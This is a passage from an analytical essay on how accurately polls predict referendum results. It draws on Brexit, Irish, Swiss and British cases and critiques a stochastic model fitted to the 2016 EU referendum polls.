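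There is decent evidence that unsure voters lean towards the status quo. In the 2016 panel, Fisher and Renwick found that people who answered "don't know" about the effects of leaving the EU were more likely to back Remain than people who expected leaving to make no difference. Earlier researchers had used ratings of how risky Brexit was, but someone who calls it very risky is confident of harm rather than unsure. The Irish votes of 2024 also fit this pattern. Ipsos B&A interviewed 3,557 people as they left polling stations for its *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024). Among Yes voters on the family amendment, 45% rated their understanding of the issues at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 31% of No voters.

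Evidence from 2016 gave less support to the claim that doubts grow during the campaign. The share answering "don't know" about each effect of Brexit fell by around a percentage point after April, and people became somewhat surer of what a Leave victory would bring. Europe was such a long-standing issue that there may have been few doubts left to raise.

Support for change can also hold or rise, and Renwick gives three circumstances in which it does. Voters may have made up their minds long before, as in Scotland's 1997 vote on devolution. Campaigners may persuade them that the status quo is no longer available, as when governments told voters who had rejected an EU treaty that a second No could endanger their country's place in the Union. Or voters may want to punish the political establishment, especially if the result is not final, as in 1992, when New Zealanders voted heavily for electoral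 reform knowing that a second referendum would follow.

Kellner, writing 17 days before the EU referendum, explained the exceptions by distinguishing "consensus" referendums from "dispute" referendums. A consensus referendum ratifies something that most parties, unions, businesses and churches already agree on, and his example was Scotland in 1997. A dispute referendum settles a real conflict, and he expected a late move to the status quo in this type. He drew on six British cases. The table gives the share for the status quo option, using the telephone polls for 2011.

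| Referendum | Two to three weeks before | Final polls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975, Common Market | 64% | 68% | 67.2% |
| 1979, Scottish devolution | 36% | 50% | 48.4% |
| 1979, Welsh devolution | 58% | 75% | 79.7% |
| 1997, Welsh devolution | about 34% | 44% | 49.7% |
| 2011, voting system | 56% | 67% | 67.9% |
| 2014, Scottish independence | about 50% | 52.5% | 55.3% |

Kellner used these cases to argue that Remain would probably gain ground, but Leave won. The cases better support relying on late polls. The average error falls from about 12 points in the earlier polls to about 3 in the final ones, which already reflected most of the movement. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because for 1975 and 2014 Kellner started from the point where support for change was highest. Adding a further drift to the final polls would have improved the forecast in four cases and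 worsened it in 1975 and in Scotland in 1979.

Elections Etc's *Do people tend to vote against change in referendums* (2016) looked at 268 referendums and found that voters backed change in 69% of them, although rules on minimum turnout or support cut the share that passed to 40%. Proposals for change often start far enough ahead to win the vote despite losing support during the campaign.

### Late polls that still missed

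When voters decide very late, even the last polls can be far from the result. Two days before Ireland's 2011 referendum on giving parliament powers of inquiry, an Ipsos MRBI poll had 57% in favour, 20% against and 23% undecided or not voting. In the referendum, 47% voted in favour. Even if all of the 23% had voted No, the poll would have implied a Yes vote of 57%, 10 points too high. Lynch reports that in a survey afterwards, 44% of No voters either could not say why they had voted No or said they had not known what the referendum was about.

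Pollsters have sometimes tried to allow for this by counting undecided voters as supporters of the status quo. Before the 2024 votes, RED C wrote in *Referendums should pass, but could be closer than anticipated* that its final poll on same-sex marriage in 2015 would have shown 80% Yes with the undecided left out. The result was 62%, and RED C concluded that almost all the undecided had voted No. But it had not checked how those people voted. Yes supporters staying at home, or No supporters avoiding the poll, could have produced the same gap. The 53 to 47 split in the British panel is better evidence because it comes from questioning the same people twice, though it covers only one vote.

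The surveys on the 2024 family amendment run from a month before the vote to the polling station door:

| Interviews | People | Yes | No | Undecided or other | Yes, excluding undecided or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish Times, early February | 1,200 | 52% | 15% | 32% | 78% |
| RED C, 23–29 February | 1,104 | 48% | 31% | 21% | 61% |
| RED C, 1–4 March | 567 | 51% | 32% | 17% | 61% |
| RED C, 5–7 March | 371 | 41% | 43% | 16% | 49% |
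| Ipsos B&A, leaving the polls, 8 March | 3,557 | 41% | 57% | 1% | 42% |
| Result | | 32% | 68% | | 32% |

Later interviews came much closer to the result. Most of the change RED C recorded came in the last three days, when "definitely No" rose from 19% to 30%. The 30% comes from 371 people, who were not the people interviewed earlier, so the rise may exaggerate how fast opinion changed. RED C also sampled all adults, but only 44% of the electorate voted. Even if we count every undecided person as a No, its last interviews put Yes at 41%, 9 points too high.

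The Ipsos B&A survey had the same 9-point error, although its respondents had just voted, so neither later changes of mind nor wrong guesses about turnout can explain it. With a sample that size, chance accounts for only about 2 points. The company found too few No voters in every region, which is evidence against careless interviewing, and the mix of ages and other characteristics was as expected. It concluded that No voters had probably refused to take part more often than Yes voters. Some No voters may instead have told the interviewer they had voted Yes, as the totals would look the same either way. Ipsos B&A's earlier exit polls had used the same method and been accurate, so a forecaster had no reason to expect an error of this size based on its record.

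## How far polls have missed across many referendums

The last Irish polls of 2011 and 2024 were badly wrong, but a forecaster needs to know how often that happens. The broadest count is Fisher and Renwick's, from the day before the UK's 2016 EU referendum. They listed 268 national referendums held in democracies since 1990, excluding Switzerland, and found polls from the last ten days before the vote for 99 of them. For each of the 99, they averaged up to six of the final polls and compared the average with the result.

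### Average drift and very large misses

On average, the status quo did 3.3 points better in the referendum than in the final polls. Much of that gap came from 19 referendums in which the polls were off by more than 10 points, sometimes by more than 20 or even 40. Fisher and Renwick could not always say why, but they mention votes that attracted little attention and poor-quality polls. Without those 19, the average gap falls to 1.5 points. In the 20 closest contests, where the final polls put support for change between 45% and 55%, it was 1.7 points.

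The 19 large misses therefore account for nearly two thirds of the total drift. They averaged about 11 points towards the status quo. Each exceeded 10 points and some were far larger, so at least one must have been in the opposite direction.

Nobody knows before the vote which polls will miss by more than 10 points, so a forecaster cannot exclude them. The 1.5-point figure is probably the better guide to a heavily polled national campaign. For an obscure proposal with one or two polls, it may be more useful to know that polls missed by more than 10 points in nearly one referendum in five.

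### The close contests

Fisher and Renwick list 34 referendums in which the final polls put the change option between 40% and 60%. In 29 of them, the side ahead in the polls won more votes. One of the 29 is Hungary's 2004 vote on dual citizenship, in which change won 51.6% but did not pass. The polls had the wrong side ahead in the other five:

| Referendum | Change, final polls | Change, result |
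|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica 2007, free trade agreement | 43.9% | 51.6% |
| Slovenia 2005, state broadcasting | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Denmark 1992, Maastricht Treaty | 52.4% | 49.3% |
| Portugal 1998, abortion | 53.0% | 49.1% |
| Ireland 2002, abortion | 53.0% | 49.6% |

Most of the referendums where polls did not show the winning side ahead were near-ties in the polls. When the polls were within 3 points of an even split, they had the winning side ahead in nine of 13 referendums. In the other 21, they had the winning side ahead every time except in Costa Rica.

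The mean absolute error across all 34 results was 2.8 points, and half the errors were smaller than 2.5. Sampling error alone cannot explain misses of that size. If each average rested on three polls of 1,000 people, the 95% margin would be 1.8 points, and about 32 of the 34 results should have fallen inside it, but only 14 did.

Support for change was lower in the result than in the polls in 23 of the 34 cases, and the average drift away from change was 1.6 points. Subtracting 1.6 points from every poll average would have reduced the mean absolute error only from 2.8 to 2.6 points, even though the correction was calculated from the same referendums. It would also have put the wrong side ahead in one more case, Slovenia's 2010 vote on its border with Croatia, where change had 51.2% in the polls and won with 51.5%. Fisher and Renwick similarly warned against counting on a late swing to Remain,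 because change had won every referendum in which it stood between 49.1% and 52.3% in the final polls. There were only five such referendums.

The spread of the errors is much larger than their average. After the correction, their standard deviation is still 3.4 points, so a 95% predictive interval would be about 7 points either side. If the final polls in a similar contest put support for change at 52%, the interval would run from about 44% to 57%. Even that may be too narrow because of how the 34 cases were selected.

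### What the list leaves out

A list limited to referendums with polls between 40% and 60% is not representative of referendums in general. When the polls are lopsided, the winner is usually easy to pick, but the polls can be much further from the actual share. For example, two days before Ireland's 2011 vote on parliamentary inquiries, a poll had Yes at 74% excluding undecided voters, and Yes got 47%. The list would exclude a referendum with final polls like that, as well as the 169 referendums for which Fisher and Renwick had no polls from the last ten days.

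The list may also lack some close contests in which the polls failed badly. No error on the list reaches 10 points, and Fisher and Renwick say they excluded extreme failures when they calculated the drift in the 20 closest contests, all of which are on the list. They write that change won 12 of the 16 referendums in which polls put its support between 50% and 60%, but the list includes only 15 such referendums, 12 of which change won. If the missing referendum is one in which the polls missed by a lot and change lost, the polls had the right side ahead in 29 of 35.

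### Which option counts as change

The measured drift also depends on which answer is counted as change, and this can be hard to decide. In July 2015, Greeks voted on whether to accept their creditors' bailout terms. Fisher and Renwick counted acceptance as the change option. It had 48% in the polls and won 38.7% of the vote, giving Greece one of the largest drifts to the status quo on their list. A reader objected in the comments that a No vote was an instruction to the government to reject the terms and was close to a vote for leaving the euro. If No is counted as change, support for change rose from 52% in the polls to 61.3% in the result.

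Reclassifying Greece alone cuts the average drift in the 20 closest contests from 1.7 points to 0.8. Another reader questioned why Fisher and Renwick had counted Yes as change in the two French votes on European treaties, in 1992 and 2005. In 1992 the governing party and the main opposition leaders backed the Maastricht Treaty as the next step in a process already under way, so a No looked more like a break with the past. Reclassifying both French votes as well cuts the drift to 0.5 points.

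None of this changes the size of the errors or how often the polls had the winning side ahead. The list is therefore decent evidence that final polls in close referendums miss by about 3 points, but weak evidence about the direction of the error.

### Ten referendums in the United Kingdom

Polls on British referendums have more clearly tended to overstate support for change. During the 2016 campaign, Fisher and Renwick looked at the ten earlier referendums in the UK or parts of it that had more than one poll in the last 30 days. Leaving out undecided respondents, the average of the final week's polls overstated the vote for change in seven of the ten. The overstatement averaged 2.25 points across all ten.

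In five of the ten referendums, the result lay outside the range of every poll from the last month. In four of these, every poll overstated support for change. In the fifth, the 1997 vote on giving the Scottish Parliament powers to vary tax, every poll understated it. In two more referendums, both in 2011, all but one of the polls overstated support for change (19 out of 20 on the voting system and six out of seven on further powers for Wales). If each of the 20 polls on the voting system had independently been equally likely to err in either direction, the chance of at least 19 erring in the same direction would have been about 1 in 25,000. Either the polls shared an error or opinion moved after most of them were taken.

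In *Pollsters consistently under-estimate the ‘status quo’ vote in their final referendum polls*, Pack averaged each company's last poll in three of these campaigns. In Wales in 2011, the status quo averaged 31% in the polls and won 37% of the vote. The figures were 64% and 68% in the voting system referendum, and 53% and 55% in Scotland in 2014. The side ahead in the polls won all three times, which may be why few people noticed the errors. Here too, the size of the error depends on which polls are used, since the final telephone polls on the voting system, which Kellner used, had the status quo at 67%.

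Polls from a month before the vote were usually worse than those from the last week. Where opinion moved during the last four weeks, it typically moved towards the status quo, so the early polls overstated change by more. Renwick's international collection, which used polls from up to a month before the vote, points the same way, with falls in support for change adding up to 13 times the rises. In the list of close contests, which uses polls from the last ten days, the falls add up to only 3.4 times the rises. Part of this contrast comes from the choice of cases, because Renwick included several huge Irish falls and the list of close contests has no error above 10 points. (The two collections overlap, but their identical counts of falls and rises are a coincidence.)

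Writing in the statistics magazine Significance, Timothy Martyn Hill (2016) followed individual polling companies through seven referendums in the UK, Ireland and Croatia. Hill counted a poll as acceptable if it came within 4 points of the actual Yes lead, or 2 points of the Yes share. The polls got closer to the result as the campaigns went on. All but one of the last polls showed the winning side ahead, but nearly all of them still missed the Yes lead by more than 4 points.

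Hill's material on 1975 shows that a late poll does not help if it asks the wrong question. Gallup asked people how they would vote on staying in the Common Market and whether Britain had been right to join. Answers to the voting question came very close to the result in the final weeks, but answers to the question about joining stayed far from it throughout.

### The timeline method

Researchers know much more about early polls in elections than in referendums, because elections recur and companies poll for months or years before them. Christopher Wlezien and Robert Erikson devised the "timeline" method to use this record. The researcher picks a lead time, say 100 days, collects the polls taken that long before each of many elections, and compares them with the results. Repeating this for 99 days, 98 days and so on gives a curve of how closely polls match results at each lead time. This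 avoids following a single campaign from day to day, where there may be no polls for weeks early on and the movement between two polls is often mostly sampling error.

Wlezien, Jennings and Erikson, in *The “Timeline” Method of Studying Electoral Dynamics*, describe the comparison at each lead time with an equation:

vote = a + b × poll + error

The slope b measures how much of a poll lead remains on election day. If b is 1, leads hold on average, while if b is 0.8, a 10-point lead shrinks to 8. The size of the remaining error measures how accurate a forecast could be after adjusting for a and b, while the mean absolute error measures how accurate the unadjusted poll is.

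These measures can rank polls differently. Wlezien and colleagues simulated one set of elections with a slope of 0.8 and little random error, and another with a slope of 1 and more random error. In the first set, the raw polls missed by 8.6 points on average, but the fitted equation had a typical error of 2.0 points. In the second, the raw polls missed by 3.6 points on average, and the equation had a typical error of 4.3. The polls in the first set were therefore less accurate but more informative to anyone who knew how to adjust them.

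Fitting the equation to the final polls of Fisher and Renwick's 34 close referendums gives a slope of 1.06. Large leads show no sign of shrinking more than small ones in the last ten days before the vote, so a forecaster has little to adjust for beyond the general drift.

The method has to fill gaps in the election data, where a given party has no poll on about nine days in ten. Wlezien and colleagues recommend drawing a straight line between the polls on either side of each gap. If a party had 46% with 60 days to go and 50% with 50 days to go, its estimate with 57 days to go would be 47.2%. This is harmless for studying past elections, but it uses a later poll that nobody had seen at that point. A real forecaster would have had to repeat the 46%, so filling the gaps this way can make early polls seem more useful than they were.

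### Errors in election polls

Jennings and Wlezien, in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, collected 30,916 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017, but left out referendum polls. The average error on a party's or candidate's share was close to 4 points between 150 and 200 days before an election, about 3 points at 50 days, and under 2 points on the eve of the vote.

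More interviews explain only part of the improvement. In the 16 countries with data on sample sizes, Wlezien and colleagues estimated a sampling variance of 1.0 to 1.5 throughout the last 200 days. That is a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.2 points, too small to explain most of a 4-point average error at the start. They also found that the error of the fitted equation fell faster during the last 30 days. In American state contests, by contrast, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found little difference between polls taken a month before the vote and those taken a week before, so how much polls improve in the last few weeks evidently depends on the type of contest.

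Polls taken 200 days before an election missed the result by an average of 5.9 points in presidential elections and 3.3 points in legislative ones. Jennings and Wlezien attribute the difference to voters' attachments to parties, which last longer than their opinions of candidates. Party habits guide voters even less in a referendum on a new question, so early referendum polls are probably as inaccurate as early presidential polls, or worse.

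Jennings and Wlezien found an average error of 2.0 points in 1,339 polls from the final week of 220 elections. Sohlberg and Branham, using an earlier version of the data, found an average error of 2.6 points. They counted each election once and, when there was no poll on the last day, used the most recent one, however old. In the countries with known sample sizes, the average error in Jennings and Wlezien's data was 1.8 points, compared with the 0.7 they would expect from sampling alone.

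Jennings and Wlezien found no increase in polling errors over seven decades, and Tudor (2023) concluded that accuracy had not notably improved since the Second World War, so polls from the 1990s are not obviously out of date as evidence. *A Moving Target?* covers 794 campaign polls from 21 British general elections and an updated version of Jennings and Wlezien's data. It attributes a substantial part of the variation in error to differences between elections, so the 34 close referendums count as only 34 observations, however many polls each one had.

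A fair comparison between elections and referendums has to account for the size of the vote shares. Polls can hardly miss by 10 points for a party on 8%, whereas both options in a close referendum are near 50%. In the final week, the average error was 2.3 points for parties with at least 20% in legislative elections and 2.7 points for candidates in presidential elections. The 2.8-point error in the 34 close referendums was only slightly larger.

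Referendum polls seem to differ from presidential polls mainly in how often they miss by a wide margin. Presidential polls had a standard deviation of 2.1 points around their average error, so a miss of more than 10 points would be over three standard deviations above the average. Referendum polls missed by more than 10 points in 19 of 99 cases. *Brexit was not a polling failure* argues that uneven turnout, refusals to take part and last-minute changes of mind are particular problems in referendums, because most referendums happen only once. Its author had made no systematic comparison, but the number of large misses supports the argument.

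### Swiss votes

Switzerland, which Fisher and Renwick left out, has by far the longest recent series of polls and results. LeeWas (2026), a Swiss polling company, lists the last polls from two regular surveys for 110 national votes since February 2014. Its own online survey for the newspapers 20 Minuten and Tamedia missed the Yes share by 5.8 points on average. GFS Bern's survey for the public broadcaster SRG missed it by an average of 6.2 points.

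| Votes | Polls used | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative elections, parties with 20% or more | Last week | 2.3 points |
| Presidential elections | Last week | 2.7 points |
| 34 close referendums | Last ten days | 2.8 points |
| Swiss votes, LeeWas | Published at least ten days before | 5.8 points |
| Swiss votes, SRG | Published at least ten days before | 6.2 points |

The lead time is a more likely cause of these misses than small samples. The LeeWas survey of August 2026 had 13,154 participants and a stated margin of error of 1.5 points. But Swiss companies publish their last figures ten days before the vote and finish interviewing even earlier. *2nd SRG trend survey on the federal vote of 30 November 2025* (Schena, 2025), the final SRG survey before that vote, described opinion on 8 November, 22 days earlier. LeeWas cautions that comparing its last polls with the results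 assumes that opinion hardly changes in the final two weeks.

The published Yes shares are also percentages of a total that includes undecided voters, which adds to the error when a proposal wins easily. In SRG's last poll on a proposal about basic medical care, 71% supported it, and the result was 88% Yes. Some of that 17-point gap presumably came from undecided voters who went on to vote Yes.

The Swiss polls generally overstated support for change, though. SRG's last polls overstated the Yes share in 68 votes and understated it in 35, and across all the votes SRG covered they overstated it by an average of 2.4 points. The LeeWas polls overstated it by about 1 point on average. These averages would be larger if the companies left out the undecided, because that raises every Yes share. In seven votes, more than half of respondents in SRG's last poll were in favour, but the proposal won less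 than half the vote.

Polling errors vary with the type of proposal. GFS Bern's *1. SRG trend survey on the federal vote of 27 September 2026* (2026) notes that popular initiatives, which citizens put on the ballot by collecting signatures, tend to lose support during a campaign. American ballot initiatives may follow a similar pattern. Catalist's *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (2021) describes a study by Jonathan Robinson, John Sides and Christopher Warshaw, which found that polls overestimate support for initiatives that are too liberal or too conservative. Moving every Swiss poll towards No would have improved forecasts for many initiatives but worsened them for widely supported measures like the one on medical care.

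One initiative in the November 2025 vote would have required every citizen to do some form of national service. It had 48% support in SRG's first poll and 32% in the second, then won 16% of the vote. The second poll's error was half that of the first, but it still overestimated support by 16 points.

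## A stochastic model of the Brexit polls and its test of late against early polls

Comparisons across many campaigns show how large polling errors usually are, but not how much each new poll adds within one campaign. The 2016 EU referendum had enough polls to study this directly. Fenner and colleagues' coverage figures for the Leave result, 14% overall and 70% in the last 20 polls, come from a model they fitted to the whole series. They took the rise as support for the adage about later polls. Both percentages depend heavily on how the model calculates its intervals and how pollsters counted undecided people.

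### The polls before any modelling

The data came from What UK Thinks (2015), a website that collected polls that used the question on the ballot paper. It lists 168 such polls, conducted between 3 September 2015 and 22 June 2016.

| Answer | Average share | Standard deviation | Referendum result | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remain | 44.45% | 4.99 points | 48.1% | 5.37 points |
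| Leave | 41.63% | 4.13 points | 51.9% | 10.40 points |
| Undecided | 14.97% | 5.42 points | | |

The undecided row covers only the 155 polls that recorded undecided respondents. Fenner and colleagues were not surprised that the errors for Leave were about twice those for Remain, because the result was unexpected. The undecided share explains the difference better, as the arithmetic below shows.

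They also checked whether each poll's lead exceeded its margin of error. Remain was ahead in 57 of the first 84 polls, but in only 42 of the last 84, which began on 23 March. The number of leads beyond the margin fell from 41 to 29, while those favouring Leave rose from 5 to 10. This count is decent evidence that the later polls were more informative, because leaving out undecided people cannot change which side is ahead. Even so, most of the leads beyond the margin in the second half were for Remain, and on these figures a Remain victory still looked quite likely.

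### The equation and its one-step form

A stochastic differential equation describes a quantity that moves continuously, partly by a fixed rule and partly at random. For the share X that chooses one answer, the model uses

dX = θ(m − X) dt + √( 2θX(1 − X) / (α + β) ) dW

The first term is the mean reversion, which pulls the share towards a long-run mean m at a rate θ. In the second term, dW is a random step, the continuous counterpart of a step in a random walk. The factor X(1 − X) makes these steps largest when the share is 50% and reduces them to zero at 0% and 100%.

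If such a process runs for long enough, the values it passes through follow a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves for proportions, with two parameters:

m = α / (α + β)

variance = m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1)

A larger α + β means that the shares stay closer to their mean.

Polls arrive one at a time, so Fenner and colleagues replaced the continuous equation with a step from each poll to the next. If x is the latest poll's figure,

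next poll = x + θ(m − x) + z × √( 2θx(1 − x) / (α + β) )

Here z is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Setting z to −1.96 and 1.96 gives the ends of a 95% interval. This step-by-step approximation, called the Euler–Maruyama method, holds the pull and the size of the random movement fixed during each step.

The model does not include sample sizes or dates. A poll of 500 people therefore counts as much as one of 5,000, and every step has length 1, whether the next poll came out a week later or the same afternoon. The 168 polls averaged about four a week, but 13 finished interviewing in the last seven days before the vote, so a step represents nearly two days on average and about half a day at the end.

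### Fitting the parameters

Fenner and colleagues estimated α and β by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed shares most probable. This step does not use the order of the polls. They then measured the distance between the fitted curve and the actual spread of the polls, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. The distance was 0.04 for Remain and 0.06 for Leave, so the beta distribution describes the spread well.

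The order of the polls affects only the estimate of θ. The model implies that the correlation between polls k places apart is exp(−θk). The team calculated the correlations at different distances, smoothed them, and chose the θ that fitted best. The estimates were 0.95 for Remain, 0.79 for Leave and almost exactly 1 for undecided.

The rows for Remain and Leave are probably swapped in the manuscript's table of α and β. The row labelled Remain has α = 59.7 and β = 83.7, which gives a mean of 41.6% and a standard deviation of 4.1 points, the figures for Leave. The row labelled Leave gives 44.5% and 5.0 points, the figures for Remain. The test results also suggest a swap, because with the rows as printed, the intervals for Leave would have reached about 56% and would almost always have contained the result.

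Putting the rows right makes the one-step forecast easy to reproduce. Suppose the latest poll has Leave at 42%:

centre = 42 + 0.79 × (41.6 − 42) = 41.7%

margin = 1.96 × √( 2 × 0.79 × 0.42 × 0.58 / 143.3 ) = 10.2 points

The 95% interval runs from 31.6% to 51.9%. For Remain, the margin is about 13 points. (The values of θ are in a separate table. If that table has the same mistake, the margins change by about a point.)

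### What the tests found

Fenner and colleagues used the first third of the polls to set starting values for the parameters. At each later poll, they calculated an interval for the next one, then refitted all the parameters to the polls so far. This is a good design because a forecaster at the time could have done the same. They also checked whether the referendum result lay inside each interval, as though the vote were the next poll.

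| Answer | Next poll inside the interval | Referendum result inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Remain | 100% | 100% |
| Leave | 98.23% | 14.16% |
| Leave, last 20 polls | | 70% |
| Undecided | 97.12% | |

For Leave, 14.16% is 16 of the 113 intervals, and 70% of the last 20 is 14, so only two of the 93 earlier intervals contained the result. Because the 14% includes the late polls, the rise looks even larger when they are compared with the earlier polls alone, from 2% to 70%.

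The intervals for the next poll were too wide. 95% intervals should miss about six polls in 113, but those for Leave missed two and those for Remain missed none. If each interval independently had a 95% chance of containing the next poll, the chance of no misses in 113 polls would be about 3 in 1,000.

The one-step approximation is the likely cause. It works well when θ is small, but here θ is close to 1, so the share should move much of the way back to its mean in one step. Solving the original equation exactly gives narrower intervals. The table shows the margins on either side of the forecast when the latest poll is at its average.

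| Answer | One-step approximation | Exact solution | Range that ignores the order of the polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 10.1 points | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |
| Remain | 13.4 points | 8.9 points | 9.7 points |

The last column is 1.96 standard deviations of the fitted distribution. A forecast of the next poll that uses the latest one should be at least as precise as a forecast that uses only the general spread, but the approximation makes it less precise. A forecaster could have ignored the order of the polls and published a narrower range that still contained about 95% of them.

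This also explains the perfect score for Remain. The actual 48.1% falls well within an interval from about 31% to 58%, but so would a heavy defeat or a clear victory for Remain.

### A result at the edge of the interval

The score for Leave is harder to interpret because the result lay very close to the upper end of the intervals. With the parameters fitted to the whole series, a poll with Leave at 42% gives an interval with an upper end of 51.87%. The result was 51.89%, so that poll counts as a miss. A poll with Leave at 43% gives an upper end of 52.1% and counts as a success.

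The upper end moves by 0.8 points for each point of change in the fitted mean, but by only about 0.24 for each point of change in the latest poll. If the mean had been 1 point lower, a poll would have needed to put Leave at 45.4% to count as a success. The same poll figure could therefore miss in March and succeed in June because the polls published in between had raised the mean. Part of the rise in coverage comes from this accumulated average and would have occurred even if the late polls were no better than the early ones.

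The score for the final ComRes poll depends on which of its figures is used. Among all the adults interviewed, 42% chose Leave and 11% were undecided. Among those who gave a voting intention, Leave had 46%. With the whole-series parameters, the 46% figure succeeds in forecasting the result but the 42% figure does not, although both come from the same interviews.

When the result lies near the edge of the polls' intervals, a movement of a few points can change the share of intervals that contain it from almost none to most. The average error would have shown a gradual improvement. The approximation adds to the problem. If the intervals had come from the exact solution, a poll would have needed Leave at about 48% or higher for its interval to contain the result. Only about four of the last 20 polls had Leave that high, so late coverage would have been nearer 20% than 70%.

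### How much of the late gain came from undecided voters

Most of the polls count undecided people in their totals, so on average they put Remain 3.7 points below its result and Leave 10.3 points below. Together, these gaps equal the average share of respondents who chose neither side, 13.9 points. Both sides' shares had to rise once these people were left out of the total, and Leave gained most of the 13.9 points.

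Excluding them puts the average Leave share at

41.63 / (41.63 + 44.45) = 48.4%

That is 3.5 points below the result. About two thirds of the apparent error for Leave therefore arose because the polls and the referendum counted different things. When two shares add up to 100%, the errors for Remain and Leave must also be the same size, so the contrast between 100% and 14% coverage would disappear.

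An interval of 10 points either side of 48.4% would run from about 38% to 58%. If Fenner and colleagues had excluded undecided people and their intervals had stayed about as wide, the interval for nearly every poll since September would probably have contained the result. Early and late polls would have had similar scores, so the test could not have provided evidence for or against the adage.

The moving averages show the undecided share falling as the vote approached, which raises the share for Leave even if the balance between the sides stays the same. Some companies also left undecided people out of their final figures, including YouGov (51% to 49%) and Populus (55% to 45%). The series combines these figures with polls in which more than a tenth of respondents were still undecided.

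The last 20 published polls had Remain and Leave at about 45% each. Given the averages for the whole series, the first 148 must have had Remain at about 44% and Leave at about 41%. Leave's published share rose by about 4 points, but its share among people who chose a side rose by only about 2, from 48% to 50%. Roughly half of Leave's late gain therefore came from fewer people being undecided or from polling companies excluding undecided people.

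The other half still counts in favour of late polls. With undecided people excluded, the gap between the average poll and the result shrank from nearly 4 points to less than 2. This improvement is real, but much smaller than the jump in coverage from 2% to 70% suggests.

Some of this remaining improvement may come from changes in the mix of telephone and online polls. In mid-May, the pollster ICM asked the same question by both methods on the same days, and had Leave at 39% by telephone and 47% online. An average of both kinds of poll can therefore move by several points when the proportion of telephone polls changes. Clarke, Goodwin and Whiteley (2016), in *Leave was always in the lead*, analysed 121 polls and concluded that, after allowing for such differences in method, Leave was almost certainly ahead throughout the last month and possibly throughout 2016. If they are right, the early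 polls contained much of the information that seemed to arrive late, but differences between methods hid it.

### How little the latest poll counts in the model

The strangest thing about using this model to support the adage is that its own forecasts barely use the latest poll. The centre of the one-step interval can be written as

centre = θ × m + (1 − θ) × x

This gives the latest poll 21% of the weight for Leave and 5% for Remain, with the rest going to the long-run mean. That mean is close to a plain average of every poll so far, so a poll from September affects it about as much as one from June.

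Lead time hardly matters either. Running the one-step form forward 100 polls instead of one widens the interval for Leave by only about 2%. If opinion behaved like this, a poll taken months before the vote would be nearly as useful as one from the last day, and the best forecast would average all the polls.

The high values of θ probably have little to do with opinion returning to a long-run level. Consecutive polls usually came from different companies, often with different methods, so their figures jumped even when few voters changed their minds. The model treats every jump as a movement in the share itself and every return as reversion to the mean. Sampling error accounts for only a small part of the variation in the polls, since its variance is about 1.6 for polls of 1,500 people, while the variance of the Leave share across the whole series was 17. The rest must come from changes in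 opinion, house and mode effects, and the treatment of undecided people.

The follow-up work gives good reason to doubt such fast reversion. Levene and Fenner (2020) studied polls before the British elections of 2017 and 2019 in *A stochastic differential equation approach to the analysis of the UK 2017*. They acknowledged that the correlation between polls may fade more slowly than the referendum model's single exponential curve allows. They replaced the single process with the sum of a fast one and a slow one, and used a gamma distribution instead of the beta.

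The slow process accounted for most of the correlation, from 75% to 97%, in all four series (the Conservatives and Labour at each election). Departures from the mean in this process took between 29 and 105 polls to shrink by half. The fast process largely disappeared within one or two polls, as expected of noise that affects a single poll.

Levene and Fenner also fitted a single exponential to each series. The rates ranged from 0.008 to 0.032 per poll, and the rate for Leave was at least 25 times as high. It seems unlikely that views on Europe returned to their mean so much faster than support for parties. The contrast may be partly due to how the curves were fitted. The referendum curve had to start at a correlation of 1, so a sharp drop after one poll forced θ upwards. The election curves could start lower, which allowed for noise in individual polls.

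### Whether the later model beat the polls

For the elections, Levene and Fenner compared the model's forecasts with those from the latest poll alone. They again used the first third of each series for starting values, and for each later poll they averaged 20 simulated forecasts.

| Party and election | Error of the latest poll | Error of the model | Model closer to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
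| Conservatives, 2017 | 2.78 points | 2.45 points | 90 of 169 times |
| Labour, 2017 | 9.88 points | 9.51 points | 97 of 169 times |
| Conservatives, 2019 | 7.19 points | 6.44 points | 230 of 379 times |
| Labour, 2019 | 5.32 points | 4.91 points | 206 of 379 times |

The model was better in every case, but only by 0.3 to 0.8 points. An average of the last five or ten polls would have been harder to beat than a single poll. The errors combine forecasts made at different times, up to about two years before each vote, so they do not show whether the model helped more early or late.

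Late polls were more useful in the 2017 election than in the 2019 one. In 2017 Labour averaged 30.5% across the whole series of polls and won 40.0% of the vote. Pulling a forecast towards the mean would have made it worse during Labour's late rise, when the newest polls were the better guide. Polls on the last day put the Conservatives 1 point ahead, and the party won by 2.4 points. In 2019 the Conservative lead averaged 10.8 points over the six weeks after parliament agreed to an election, and was 11 points on the last day. The Conservatives won by 11.4 points, so the final polls were barely more accurate than the campaign average.

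### What a fairer test would need

A better test on the 2016 polls would exclude undecided people from every poll, or estimate how they would vote, so that the polls were comparable with the result. It would estimate a separate lean for each company and for telephone and online interviewing, and give larger samples more weight. It would also count time in days, so that a forecast made in November allowed for seven months of possible change instead of only the change expected between one poll and the next.

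The scoring should take account of the width of the intervals as well as their coverage. One standard score for a 95% interval, where lower is better, is

score = width + 40 × distance by which the result falls outside

The interval for Remain is nearly 27 points wide, so it scores about 27 even though it contains the result. An interval 8 points wide that misses by 0.1 scores 12. A forecaster would rightly prefer the second, although only the first counts as a success. Plotting this score against the number of days before the vote would show whether later polls allowed better intervals, and the score would not jump when the result crossed the edge of an interval.

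To test whether the late polls added information, one would compare a forecast from the polls up to 15 June with one that also includes the 13 polls that finished after that date. A forecast that leaned towards Leave by chance would look good at every lead time, so one would also have to apply the same procedure, unchanged, to many other referendums to estimate how much information the last week of polls usually adds.

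## Bayesian models of the Scottish and Brexit poll series

Wiśniowski and colleagues built a model that measures time in days, gives larger samples more weight, estimates each polling company's lean, and treats the share of undecided people separately from the split between the two sides. It therefore avoids most of the problems in the coverage test that Fenner and colleagues ran on the Brexit polls. Wiśniowski's team first needed the model to forecast Scottish migration, which depended on whether Scotland would vote for independence on 18 September 2014, and later applied it to the EU referendum.

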